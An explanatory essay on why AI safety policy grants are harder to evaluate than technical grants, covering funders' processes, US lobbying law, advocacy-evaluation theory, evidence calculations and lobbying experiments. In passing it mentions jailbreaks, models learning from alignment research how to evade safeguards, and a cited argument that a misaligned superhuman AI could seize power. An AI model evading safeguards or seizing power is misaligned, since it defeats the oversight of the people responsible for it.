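# Why AI policy grants are harder for funders to evaluate than technical research grants

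## What AI safety funders pay for and how they judge it

AI safety philanthropy is private giving meant to reduce the harm that advanced AI could cause. Most of it targets catastrophes, such as a terrorist using AI to help build a biological weapon, or people losing control of AI systems. The field received about $9 million in donations in 2017, and its largest funder alone plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which the same funder supports.

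AI safety funders make two broad kinds of grants. Technical research grants support scientific or engineering work on making AI systems safe, and policy grants support work meant to change what governments or companies do about AI. Many funders say that policy grants are harder to evaluate. They may mean that it is harder to pick a good policy grant in advance, or that it is harder to tell afterwards whether one did any good. A funder might have only the second problem if it chooses well by backing able people but never learns which of them made a difference.

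### The grants

Policy grants cover a wide span of activity:

- Policy research. Researchers work out what a government or an AI company could do and what would follow. The early grants listed in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* include money for the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University.
- Fellowships and training. Officials, and people who hope to become officials, learn about AI. The same list has several grants to the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, for training and advice to governments. More recently the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, used a grant to start a fellowship in practical policy skills.
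- Legislative drafting. Experts help lawmakers write a bill. Open Philanthropy's favourite precedent comes from nuclear policy. In 1991 the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on the Soviet arsenal, and one of its authors, Ash Carter, then helped Senate staff draft the Nunn-Lugar Act, which paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons.
- Public campaigns. Campaigners rally people for or against a measure. 80,000 Hours counts the campaign that stopped a moratorium on state AI laws among the work that relied on philanthropy.
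- Lobbying. Lobbyists press legislators on specific bills. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) includes $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy sister of a research charity. The sum is general support, which the recipient may spend as it sees fit, so nobody can read off from it how much went on lobbying.

In the same 2025 round, the technical grants the fund recommended included $548,000 for METR, which tests what AI models can do on their own (model evaluations). The fund also recommended $276,000 for Timaeus, which studies how structure forms inside neural networks as they train (interpretability), and $140,000 for the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, which works on the mathematics of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend.

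Some projects combine technical and policy work. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance invited work on model evaluations and the cybersecurity of AI models, as well as law and international cooperation. Building a test of whether a model can help make a weapon is engineering, but people often commission such tests to change policy. The contrast between policy and technical grants is clearest at the extremes, such as between a campaign against a bill and a proof about learning algorithms.

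### What US law allows

Under American tax law, a 501(c)(3) charity, the kind whose donors can deduct their gifts, may lobby only if lobbying is not a "substantial part" of its activities. It can instead choose a spending cap, which is less vague. The cap starts at 20% of the first $500,000 of its budget for charitable work and never exceeds $1 million a year. Research that sets out the facts fully and fairly and does not urge readers to contact legislators generally does not count as lobbying, even if it reaches a conclusion about a bill.

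Private foundations face a stricter rule and owe a penalty tax on any grant they earmark for lobbying. They may still give unrestricted support to a public charity that lobbies, or pay for the non-lobbying part of a project. A 501(c)(4) organisation, a non-profit "social welfare" group, may make lobbying its main activity, but its donors get no charitable deduction. Advocacy groups therefore often pair a charity that does research and education with a 501(c)(4) that lobbies on bills.

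Under these rules, a private foundation cannot pay a charity to get a named bill passed and then judge it by whether the bill passed. It has to support the organisation as a whole. Open Philanthropy told applicants that it set a higher standard for general support than for a defined project, because such requests are broader and more complex to assess. So because of the law, some policy money goes to general support, which this funder found harder to judge. The effect is limited, since technical groups such as METR also receive general support, and Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's name since late 2025) can send lobbying grants through other funding partners.

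### Who decides

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest AI safety funder, and most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. A staff member called the grant investigator makes the case for a grant, and the investigator's manager and senior leadership then approve or reject it. Coefficient recommends approved grants to a partner that holds the money and runs legal checks. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, over 99.5% of recommended grants go through, so in practice Coefficient decides which grants are made.

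The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, with advice from outside evaluators called recommenders. For its main 2026 round, the fund planned to have twelve recommenders, divided among a general panel, a freedom panel and a fairness panel. An application normally needs an advance from a trusted "speculator" to qualify. Each recommender then estimates how much good each additional amount of money would do at each organisation, and Tallinn specifies how much he wants to defer to each recommender. Software uses both sets of numbers to calculate the grant amounts, which Tallinn can adjust.

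A project can win a large grant this way with little support outside one panel. In 2025 Encode, an AI advocacy group, got $504,000 through the freedom panel and $12,000 through the main one. PIBBSS, a technical research organisation, shows the same pattern, with $1,002,000 and $12,000, so Encode's split doesn't show that policy work in particular divides evaluators. The sums are also an unreliable measure of how highly each panel rated a project, because money from one panel lowers the value of adding more from another.

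Recommenders have little time. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has served three times, reported in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (thezvi, 2025) that he worked well beyond the required hours and still could not seriously investigate every promising application. He relied heavily on rules of thumb for both technical and policy groups.

Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors, who make the final decision. Its *Grantmaking* requires at least two staff members to regard an opportunity as exceptional before it goes to a donor. Longview's staff also run pooled money, including a private fund that supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, some of them for advocacy, according to *Frontier AI Fund*. Longview is closing its public fund, which it opened in 2022 so that any donor could support what *Emerging Challenges Fund* calls "effective, legible work". Work is "legible" in this sense if an outsider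 can judge it from public evidence.

The Long-Term Future Fund, for years the usual place to apply for a small grant, is closing as well. EA Funds, its parent body, counts more than 820 grants made after 2017, worth just under $35 million. The fund's managers mostly worked elsewhere in the field and made grants part-time. In *Closing the LTFF*, the 2026 announcement, the outgoing lead explained that he and his colleagues had other work they valued more. He added that some of the grants he was most excited about, including those for work close to policy and advocacy, those to individuals and those to companies, had taken disproportionate time and created legal risk. The old managers will oversee the distribution of up to three-quarters of the remaining money, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform where evaluators rank projects and funders choose whose rankings to follow. The rest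 will help start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head and expects to make grants mostly below $150,000.

### From proposal to renewal

A grant starts with either a proposal or the funder's own idea. Open Philanthropy's governance call asked applicants for a form that took about an hour and, if staff liked it, a full proposal that took two to six hours. Coefficient has since paused the call. Julian Hazell, who had just left the team, wrote in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) that this was partly because the team wanted more time for "active" grantmaking, in which staff think up a project and look for someone to run it. In that case, an investigator may have to assess a plan they helped invent, and the main check becomes the approval of senior colleagues.

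An investigation at Coefficient typically lasts one to three months and takes around 20 hours of the applicant's time. The investigator looks for a sound theory of change, the steps by which the work is supposed to lower the risk from AI. The investigator also considers track record, judgement, budget and awareness of what could go wrong. Longview's staff ask what would happen without the grant and why it might fail, and they write down concrete predictions of its effects that they can check later.

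Applicants have reason to overstate the value of their work, so grantmakers also ask former colleagues for references and consult neutral experts. According to 80,000 Hours, AI safety grantmakers rely mostly on personal heuristics, gut feeling, conversations with peers and the results of similar grants, and reserve rough calculations for narrower questions, such as how likely a bill is to pass Congress.

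The two kinds of grant differ in what the investigator wants to know about the applicant. For a researcher, the investigator wants to know about technical skill, which an expert can test by reading the researcher's papers. For the founder of a think tank, the investigator also wants to know whether politicians will take this person seriously. The guide quotes a remark its author often heard, "I don't think this person would come across well on Capitol Hill." That judgement may be shrewd, but an outsider would struggle to check it.

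Coefficient's leaders usually take a week or two to make the decision. By default, Coefficient doesn't ask for a formal written report afterwards. Exceptions include grants for lobbying and grants to individuals, companies and some foreign organisations, because the law or a funding partner may require a brief account of the work or the spending. Such a report can show that the grantee used the money as agreed, but it may not show whether the lobbying changed anyone's vote.

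For most grants, the investigator also checks in with the grantee, commonly every six months. When the money runs low, the funder investigates again to decide whether to renew the grant. Open Philanthropy said in its call that it preferred to start with one or two years of funding and give more once there was evidence of success, so the first serious judgment of a grantee tends to come early.

### Outputs and outcomes

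An output is something a grantee produces, such as a paper, a piece of code, a briefing or a meeting. An outcome is a change that the output was meant to cause, such as a new law or a safety method that companies adopt. For example, Carter's report on the Soviet arsenal was an output, while the Nunn-Lugar Act and the programme's elimination of 7,616 nuclear warheads by 2013 were outcomes.

Attribution lies between the two, and means deciding how much of an outcome one grantee caused, compared with what would have happened without it. This is hard to judge even in this celebrated case. By Carter's own later account, which Open Philanthropy quotes in a note, the two senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when he briefed them. The grant may have brought the act forward or improved it, but it is unclear from the record whether the act depended on it. The policy fellowship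 mentioned above raises the same question on a smaller scale, since the think tank had considered the idea before a Coefficient grantmaker suggested it.

Funders follow up on grants in two ways. In monitoring, they track whether the grantee is doing what it promised. Coefficient's check-ins on progress and obstacles are mostly monitoring. In impact evaluation, funders later judge what difference the grant made. Longview's staff attempt this when they ask whether a grant has made the world better and whether they would make it again.

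Attribution is also a problem for technical research. Anyone can inspect METR's published measurements of the length of task that AI models can complete. But establishing whether those measurements have made any AI system safer is about as hard as establishing the effect of a policy briefing. If technical grants are easier to evaluate, it is probably because their outputs are easier to inspect.

### The claim and its four parts

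The argument that policy grants are harder to evaluate than technical grants has four parts. Each part compares the two, so it fails if technical grants have the same problem to the same degree.

Policy outcomes arrive late and have many causes. A bill can take years to pass, and officials, companies and rival campaigns all try to influence it, but a funder has to decide whether to renew a grant after a year or two.

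Much policy work is confidential. Hazell, who spent two and a half years on Coefficient Giving's governance team, wrote that many of the most impressive successes he knew of were "fairly sensitive", and he advised sceptics to ask grantmakers in private. Coefficient may leave a grant out of its public database if the recipient works in a sensitive political or legal setting. This secrecy hampers outsiders more than the funder, who can ask the grantee directly but may still find it hard to get a second opinion.

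Some grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regretted funding advocacy that provoked a backlash. Others regretted funding poor research that discredited a promising approach, so the risk of doing harm is not unique to policy work. But Open Philanthropy reported that its staff met "sign uncertainty", not knowing whether success would do good or harm, more often in AI governance than in grants for technical alignment research. In its example, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of creating 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so its expected value is 40 units. If the grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value falls to 20, although it is still twice as likely to help as to harm.

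The last argument is that policy work leaves few outputs that outsiders can evaluate. A technical group can publish its paper, code and data for any competent outsider to check for mistakes. A conversation with a senator's adviser leaves nothing similar to check, and the adviser may have good reasons never to mention it. This argument applies most to lobbying and private advice, and much less to policy research, which think tanks do publish.

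## The theoretical case that policy outcomes teach funders little

*The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Teles and Schmitt, 2011) argues that funders learn very little from policy outcomes, such as whether a bill passed. This is a problem for a funder who cannot inspect a lobbyist's work and might judge the lobbyist by results instead. Steven Teles is a political scientist, and Mark Schmitt once directed policy at a large foundation. They were writing about health care, climate and schools, so their argument applies to AI only if AI politics works similarly.

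### Why political results are hard to read

Teles and Schmitt think the tools funders use to evaluate service programmes, such as food banks and job-training classes, are almost useless for advocacy, because political change is nonlinear. A funder can test a service programme with controlled experiments and copy what works from one place to another. A food bank also makes visible progress every day, even if it only serves one more breakfast. But a political issue can stay off the agenda for decades and then move within months, so a funder looking at a quiet year can't tell a failing campaign from one that is about to succeed.

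Teles and Schmitt's main evidence is a pair of American campaigns. Supporters of health care reform spent hundreds of millions of dollars over decades. They held talks with small-business groups that could have blocked a bill, and by 2007 they had set aside tens of millions for grassroots pressure on key legislators. Congress passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010. Climate campaigners used a similar strategy for more than a decade to promote cap and trade, a limit on emissions with tradable permits. They had the backing of large companies and a former vice president with an Oscar-winning film, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt suspect that the difference was mostly luck, though they accept that one campaign may have been more skilful. Two cases can't settle the question, but they illustrate the pair's argument that a funder who had paid for both campaigns couldn't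 have settled it from the results either.

AI policy may follow the same pattern. Caleb Watney, whom Coefficient Giving named in 2026 to take over its US AI policy grants, thinks major AI laws will probably come in sudden bursts. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, he compares this to the year after Sputnik, when the United States created NASA. He wants experts to have draft laws ready for such a moment. A funder who pays for those drafts may see no outcome for years, whether the drafts are excellent or worthless.

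Advocates also face opponents who adapt. Phone calls to Congress once showed legislators that many voters cared about an issue, but they became nearly useless when every group organised them. Strategic lawsuits worked well in the 1970s until their targets formed their own organisations and learned to counter them. A tactic's past success is therefore weak evidence that it will work again. Some technical researchers have the same problem, because people who write jailbreaks (prompts that get an AI model to ignore its safeguards) respond to each new defence, so a defence that passes this year's tests may fail next year's.

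The causes of a political result are spread over many years and groups. Health care reform owed something to Dartmouth academics who studied medical costs, and something to organisers who campaigned for a broad progressive agenda and hardly worked on health care. Benefits can also come in unexpected ways. Campaigners for the Equal Rights Amendment failed to change the US constitution, but courts later delivered much of what they wanted. A funder who judged the campaign by its stated goal would have recorded a failure.

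Funders often try to get around this by setting interim goals, such as winning a state referendum or passing a modest first law. Teles and Schmitt warn that these can mislead too. The referendum may be a one-off, the modest law may convince politicians that they have dealt with the problem, and an early win may mobilize opponents. Even a major law may not last. Airline deregulation did, but the Tax Reform Act of 1986 was undone over the following years.

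### Judging organisations and portfolios

Teles and Schmitt conclude that evaluating advocacy depends on trained judgement and that no general method will work. They compare a good evaluator to a foreign intelligence analyst, who weighs official reports against insiders' accounts, knows that some of them are lying, and learns from the lies too.

Teles and Schmitt advise funders to judge organisations rather than individual campaigns, by asking whether a group adapts when its tactics stop working, whether it attracts good people, and whether policymakers listen to it. Simple measures can mislead, because a group that keeps losing young staff to more prominent organisations may be training people for the whole field. Other groups usually know who does good work, but competitors tend to be too harsh and friends too kind, and neither will be frank with a consultant they have just met. Teles and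 Schmitt admired conservative foundations whose staff spent their time reading what grantees wrote instead of asking for long reports full of metrics.

They also advise funders to back many organisations and strategies, accept that a lot of them will fail, and judge the portfolio by its average return over the longest feasible period. Some of the good and bad luck then cancels out.

Grantmakers improve their judgement by finding out when they were wrong. If political results are as uninformative as Teles and Schmitt claim, a grantmaker who follows this advice could misjudge groups for years without noticing. Teles and Schmitt say events have vindicated the conservative foundations many times, but they give no evidence. They also rely on political success to show that a method worked, which is the inference they warn funders against. The portfolio advice is limited too, since twenty grants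 that all depend on the same election will succeed or fail together.

*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post from Coefficient Giving, says its staff have been learning for more than a decade, partly from seeing what impact hundreds of AI grants did or didn't have and partly from private information about grantees. If so, insiders can learn more from results than the theory implies. But the post was meant to attract job applicants, and it doesn't give examples or separate policy grants from technical ones.

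Teles and Schmitt discussed their article in a 2023 interview, *A shield not a sword*, with Firetail, a consultancy that bases much of its approach on it. They said they had wanted to help advocates resist funders who demanded proof, before a campaign began, that it would work within two or three years. Teles compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers. Advocates need a bullet ready, but chance mostly decides when the gun fires. He added that people almost always read too much into political victories, because a group with a terrible strategy may have been lucky.

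He was less hostile to measurement than the article might suggest. He wanted groups to measure whatever helped them improve, but worried this would become an audit once donors started looking. Schmitt thought professional evaluators had absorbed much of the article and that funders now cared more about building institutions than about short campaigns. Neither offered new evidence that funders who rely on trained judgement choose better grantees.

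### Four factors in the value of a grant

The value of a policy grant depends on the chance that the outcome happens, the share of it that the grantee caused, how much the outcome matters, and its sign (good or harmful). Multiplying the four gives a rough expected value:

value = chance × share × size × (probability of good − probability of harm)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bill to license AI developers has a 30% chance of passing with a grantee's help and a 20% chance without it. The grantee accounts for ten of the thirty percentage points, or one third. Suppose also that the law would either raise or lower the risk from AI by 100 units, and that the funder is 75% sure it would lower it. The grant is worth 0.30 × 1/3 × 100 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 5 units. If the funder comes to think the law is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it, the grant's value drops to zero, however skilled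 the grantee is at lobbying.

The formula is a simplification because its factors affect one another. For instance, sponsors often weaken a bill to get it passed, which raises the first factor and lowers the third.

The same formula works for a technical grant. For example, a funder might fund the development of a method for detecting when an AI model is deceiving its users, hoping that AI companies will adopt it.

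| Factor | Licensing bill | Method for detecting deception | Harder to estimate for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the outcome | Past bills give a rough guide, and anyone can see whether this one passed | The method may not work, and companies may not disclose whether they use it | Technical grant |
| Share caused by the grantee | Many groups and officials work on the same bill | Papers have named authors and dates, though rivals might soon have found the same thing | Policy grant |
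| Size | Depends on enforcement and on whether later governments keep the law | Depends on whether the method still works on more capable models | Both |
| Sign | The law might push development to less careful countries | The method might help someone build a more dangerous system | Usually the policy grant |

The first row goes against the usual claim. A funder can look up whether a bill became law, but may never find out whether a company uses a particular safety method. Technical grants have their clearest advantage in the second row, because a research group can normally show which results are its own.

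The size of a result is a poor guide to the value of either kind of grant. In technical work, a good score on a safety test need not mean a safer model. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability, and found that many of the safety scores rose with general ability and with the computing power used in training. A laboratory could therefore report a real and repeatable gain on such a test just by using a stronger model.

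### How much evidence a bill provides

A funder would learn slowly about a policy group from whether its bills pass. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a good group raises a bill's chance of passing from 20% to 30%, and a useless group leaves it at 20%. A bill is then 1.5 times as likely to pass if the group is good (0.30 ÷ 0.20). It is 0.875 times as likely to fail (0.70 ÷ 0.80), so a failure counts slightly against the group.

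To combine the evidence from several bills, the funder multiplies these ratios, which is the same as adding their logarithms. If an event has probability *p* when the group is good and *q* when it is useless, a good group's record gives, on average, this much evidence per bill:

*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

With *p* = 0.30 and *q* = 0.20, the result is about 0.028 nats per bill (the nat is the unit for natural logarithms). A record that is ten times as likely if the group is good provides ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, which takes about 82 bills. A group that worked on four bills a year would need about twenty years, while funders often have to decide on renewal after one or two. Six wins in a row would also be enough, but even a good group has less than a one in a thousand chance of winning its first six.

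By comparison, suppose that 80% of a good laboratory's results replicate, meaning other researchers get the same result when they repeat the work, and that 40% of a weak laboratory's do. The same formula gives about 0.335 nats per result, so about seven results are enough to tell the two apart.

A funder's confidence after seeing 10 to 1 evidence that a group is good depends on its confidence beforehand. A funder that started at even odds would end up at 10 to 1, or about 91% sure that the group was good. If it had started out thinking that only a tenth of such groups were good, it would end up about 53% sure.

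The gap between 82 and seven comes entirely from the invented percentages. If a good policy group could raise a bill's chance from 20% to 60%, about six bills would be enough. The theory therefore holds only if good groups have small effects on their bills, which field experiments on lobbying can partly test. A funder can also look for better evidence than the final vote. Suppose that 60% of the time a bill's drafters would say a good group had helped them, and 20% of the time they would say the same of a useless group. About six honest conversations would then give the funder as much evidence as 82 votes. Teles and Schmitt want evaluators to do roughly this, though it depends heavily on the drafters being honest.

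In another way, the example makes policy grants look too easy to evaluate, because it assumes the funder knows that a bill would have a 20% chance of passing without the group. Real funders have to guess that chance. If 30% of a group's bills pass, the group may be helping hard bills pass, or it may be picking easy bills and making no difference. Data on more bills won't settle this unless the funder can compare them with similar bills the group didn't work on.

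Pooling results across groups helps a little. Twenty groups with four bills each produce 80 bills in a year, which is nearly enough to show whether groups of this kind do any good, provided the groups are about equally good and the outcomes of their bills aren't correlated. This partly supports Teles and Schmitt's advice on portfolios, but the funder still can't tell from the pooled record which of the twenty groups to renew.

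Replicating a result does not show that the risk from AI fell. The result can concern a danger that never arises or a method that no company uses. A funder would learn about a laboratory's outputs from seven results, whereas the vote on a bill is an outcome. To learn about the laboratory's outcomes, the funder would have to count the safety methods that companies adopted because of its work, and there may be no more of those than there are laws.

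### Disagreement about which goals do good

Even after 82 bills, the funder would know only that the group gets bills passed, and might still not know whether the bills do good. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grants for AI governance, raised this problem in a 2020 post about its early grants. He asked whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk, or increase it by favouring states with lower safety standards. He was just as unsure about speeding up AI, which might make politics more cooperative by raising economic growth but would leave less time to develop safeguards.

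A year later, Muehlhauser (2021), in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, described three bottlenecks that kept his team from spending as much as it wanted to:

- Very few people shared the funder's longtermism, its concern for how AI will affect the very long-run future, and fewer still had the skills for AI governance.
- Nobody knew which intermediate goals, such as a licensing law, were worth pursuing or even did more good than harm.
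- It was hard to commission research on that question from people who weren't longtermists, because they would approach it from a different angle.

These bottlenecks made one another worse. With clear goals, the funder could have paid anyone who pursued them well, whatever their views on the far future. But it had few people who could work out those goals, so much of the money went to research, training and career support.

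Muehlhauser spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field and found very little consensus about which were net positive, perhaps less than a few years earlier. They disagreed even about whether slower AI progress would lower the risk. He thought agreement had been harder to reach than in Open Philanthropy's work on pandemics. This is one grantmaker's impression of private conversations, and surveys better measure how far experts disagree.

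A commenter who had helped governments plan for the long term objected that the field had barely tried, and proposed goals that seemed hard to dispute, such as preparing key officials to make good decisions in an AI crisis. Muehlhauser replied that people had done a fair amount of this work in private, and that it had usually failed to convince anyone who didn't already agree. People didn't agree even on making government smarter about AI, though some critics thought it unimportant rather than harmful. Part of the disagreement was therefore about how much good it would do, rather than whether it would do harm, which makes the problem somewhat less severe than his original post implied.

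### How the funder's view changed

By April 2023, Muehlhauser was willing to name goals. *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser 2023) says that much had changed and lists measures he thought would reduce the risk, including licences for developing the most capable models, tracking of advanced chips, and compulsory reporting of some AI incidents. He presented these as personal opinions and warned that, on further analysis or in practice, they might do more harm than good.

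He also changed his mind about subsidies for American chip factories and government money for AI research. A year earlier he had weakly favoured both. He now weakly expected both to do harm, partly because they would probably bring powerful AI sooner, though he said that more analysis could change his mind again. A funder who shared his views and had helped to win the chip subsidies would have counted the same law as a success in 2022 and a mistake in 2023.

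Muehlhauser later became more confident that some policy outcomes had helped. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, he counted export controls on chips, a draft code of practice for the EU's AI law, and the AI companies' own safety policies as arguable progress on the worst risks. But he credited dozens of people who had worked for years, mostly behind the scenes. So even the outcomes he thought had helped had too many causes for a funder to divide the credit easily.

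Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser's employer, moved in the same direction but didn't claim the question was settled. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), Berger and Oehlsen presented his 2020 doubts as part of the funder's early days, but they still reported substantial disagreement among experts about how different policies would affect the risks. Open Philanthropy responded by trying several theories of change and funding people who disagree. For example, it had supported one group that found language models could help untrained people develop new pathogens and another that found the models of the time added little to the danger of a biological attack.

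Watney prefers policies that look good in many possible futures and that a government can later reverse. He sees essentially no downside to a well-funded Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that assesses AI progress. It would need about $84 million a year. His proposal resembles the "smarter government" goal for which Muehlhauser could find no consensus in 2021. Experts may have reached agreement since then, or Coefficient Giving may have a new grantmaker with different views. But Marsh calls near-term AI policy confusing in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the forecasting group AI Futures. He finds that some proposals look great at first but fail once he traces their effects through a scenario.

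### Whether technical research avoids the problem

It can also be unclear whether a technical grant will do more good than harm, as Open Philanthropy acknowledged in a note to its 2020 post. One of Muehlhauser's twelve ideas was government funding for alignment research, and he warned that a badly specified programme could widen the gap between what AI systems can do and researchers' ability to make them safe.

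Technical experts have also reversed themselves. According to Watney, the consensus in AI safety two or three years ago was that developers should include alignment research in a model's initial training text, so that the model would understand what people want from it. The emerging view is that they should leave this research out, because a model can learn from it how to evade the safeguards it describes. This resembles Muehlhauser's reversal on chip subsidies. A grant to promote the practice would have seemed helpful at first and harmful later.

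Alignment methods can also be used for censorship. In *Position*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that the techniques that stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre. They cite reports that China's internet regulator makes companies prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Ball and Hackemann don't want alignment research to stop, and their evidence doesn't show that any particular research grant increased censorship. China censored the internet long before chatbots, and its companies might have developed the same techniques without outside help. Blaming a technical grant for harm therefore raises the same attribution problem as crediting a lobbyist for a law.

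Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, make a more general argument about AI that outperforms people at virtually all intellectual work. Such a system may seize power for itself if it doesn't share its makers' goals, or be used by its makers to seize power if it reliably does what they want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, though they see no reason in principle why every technique must. Their argument depends on systems that don't exist yet, and a funder who considers misalignment a much greater danger than misuse can accept it and still regard alignment research as good on balance. They also expect some technical work, including research on making models robust and controlling them, to reduce the danger of misuse.

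Open Philanthropy has had more trouble with sign uncertainty in governance than in technical work. This is still the only direct comparison among these sources, and it favours technical grants. But on Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's view, whether an alignment grant does good or harm depends partly on who will control the aligned system and what limits they will face. Those are governance questions, so a funder who avoids policy grants because their effects are too uncertain may still have to guess about policy to judge technical grants.

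## Experiments, large studies and historical cases of policy influence

The estimate that a funder needs about 82 bills to recognise a good policy group rests on invented percentages. Researchers have measured some real effects, though, by randomly choosing which politicians get a briefing, a phone call or a visit from a lobbyist and comparing them with politicians who don't. None of these experiments was about AI. They recorded whether officials adopted a policy, voted for a bill or agreed to a meeting, which is quite different from measuring one advocacy group's effect on one major law.

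### Briefing mayors on research

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment closest to the work of a think tank. The team worked with a national association of Brazilian municipalities that held a convention for newly elected mayors in 2016. They picked 881 of 1,818 mayors at random and invited them to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. The presenter went through several studies showing that such letters get more people to pay their taxes, and handed out a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent reminders.

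About 38% of the invited mayors came. Keen mayors might have been more likely to attend and might have sent letters anyway, so Hjort and colleagues used the random invitations to isolate the effect of attending. They estimated that attending raised the chance of using reminders by 10.3 percentage points, compared with a rate of 31.7% among the uninvited. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly lie between about zero and 21 points, and the result just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The average gain across all invited mayors, including those who didn't come, was about four points.

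A rise from 31.7% to 42% provides about 0.023 nats of evidence per mayor. A funder would need about 99 mayors' decisions to get 10 to 1 evidence that the briefings worked, which is close to the 82 bills in the invented example. If the true effect were half as large, the funder would need almost four times as many. Brazil has 5,570 municipalities, so an organisation that briefs its mayors can get enough decisions from one convention, but a group that briefs the US Congress on AI bills can't get that many.

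The conditions were also unusually good for changing policy. Reminder letters are cheap, easy to send and not very controversial, and a Brazilian mayor can introduce them without the legislature's support. The invitation came from an organisation the mayors trusted. Hjort and colleagues can't rule out that some mayors just learned that reminders existed, or that a recommendation without any research would have worked as well. They also relied on what officials told them about the letters and didn't observe whether tax payments rose.

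In a separate experiment, they tested an earlier step, whether research changes officials' minds. They offered 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, the results of a study of programmes for young children. On average, the officials gave up raffle tickets worth about $36 to see the results, then moved their estimates towards the study's findings. About a quarter didn't change their estimates. A policy group could run a similar test on the officials it briefs, though it would show only that those officials had learned something.

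### Messages from voters

Daniel Bergan, a researcher at Michigan State University, measured how contact from constituents affected legislators' votes. In *Contacting your legislator*, he estimates that constituents' emails to New Hampshire state legislators in favour of smoke-free workplace bills raised support on the critical votes by 20 percentage points. In Michigan, he and Rick Cole arranged for constituents to phone a random selection of legislators about a bill. Legislators who got calls were 11% to 12% more likely to support it, whatever their party and however safe their seat (Bergan 2015, *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*).

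These are large effects for very little effort. *Writing Your Representatives*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money), reports that the New Hampshire legislators got about three emails each. That number is less surprising given that each legislator represents only about 3,000 people. The Michigan legislators got 22, 33 or 65 calls, and the experiment was too small to show whether the extra calls made any difference.

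The results may not carry over to AI bills. Each experiment dealt with a single issue in a state legislature, and Bergan expects smaller effects on well-publicised issues that divide the parties. The tactic may also have become less effective, as Teles and Schmitt warn can happen with any tactic. With email, sending ten thousand messages costs about as much as sending a hundred, and offices have had to find ways to handle the volume. In a survey of state legislators, *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* found that the number of messages made no difference on prominent issues and counted against the sender on obscure ones. Surveys are weaker evidence than experiments, because legislators may not know or admit what sways them, but Bergan published his New Hampshire results in 2009, and legislators get more email now.

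*Writing Your Representatives* also estimates what it would cost to change the fate of a bill. It multiplies the shift in a legislator's vote per message by the number of legislators and the chance that a small shift in votes changes the result. The estimate for Michigan is about 17,000 messages. The estimate for Congress, adjusted for the larger population and greater competition for attention, is 2.2 million messages at a cost of $58 million, most of it volunteers' time. The writer would probably pay that for a federal version of California's or New York's AI safety law.

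The 90% range for the cost runs from $4 million to $500 million, a factor of 125. The writer acknowledges that two experiments, each on a single bill, are limited evidence. The model also starts from bills that come to a vote, and many important bills never do, like the climate bill that didn't reach the Senate floor. Still, it shows what a funder has to assume to extrapolate from an experiment to a law.

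### Meetings and lobbyists

A funder can easily count a group's meetings with officials. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) tested one reason why some groups get better meetings than others. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaigning organisation, emailed 191 members of the House of Representatives to ask them to meet some of its supporters about a bill to ban a chemical. All the supporters had donated to political campaigns. The requests were identical except that the emails to 64 randomly chosen offices called the supporters "local campaign donors", while the emails to the other 127 called them "local constituents".

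Eight of the 64 offices that heard about the donations (12.5%) offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with three of the other 127 (2.4%). Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, although it rests on eleven meetings. The two groups of offices were about equally likely to offer a meeting of some kind, at 48% and 43%, so the word "donors" mainly changed how senior the official was. The email did not say the supporters had donated to the member they wanted to see.

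The better meetings had no visible effect on the bill. Nine members cosponsored it during the experiment, in equal proportions from the two groups, and several of their offices had never answered the request. The House didn't vote on it. Kalla and Broockman point out that nine cosponsors are too few to show whether access matters. But when a grantee shows a funder a list of senior meetings, the list may reflect the wealth of the grantee's supporters.

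Few experiments have involved actual lobbyists. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, ran four with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. In the first, a disabled veteran who campaigned for other veterans briefed legislators in their offices on randomly chosen bills. He saw 22 of the 24 legislators on his list. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he was assigned to cover with them and 16.3% of the bills in the control group.

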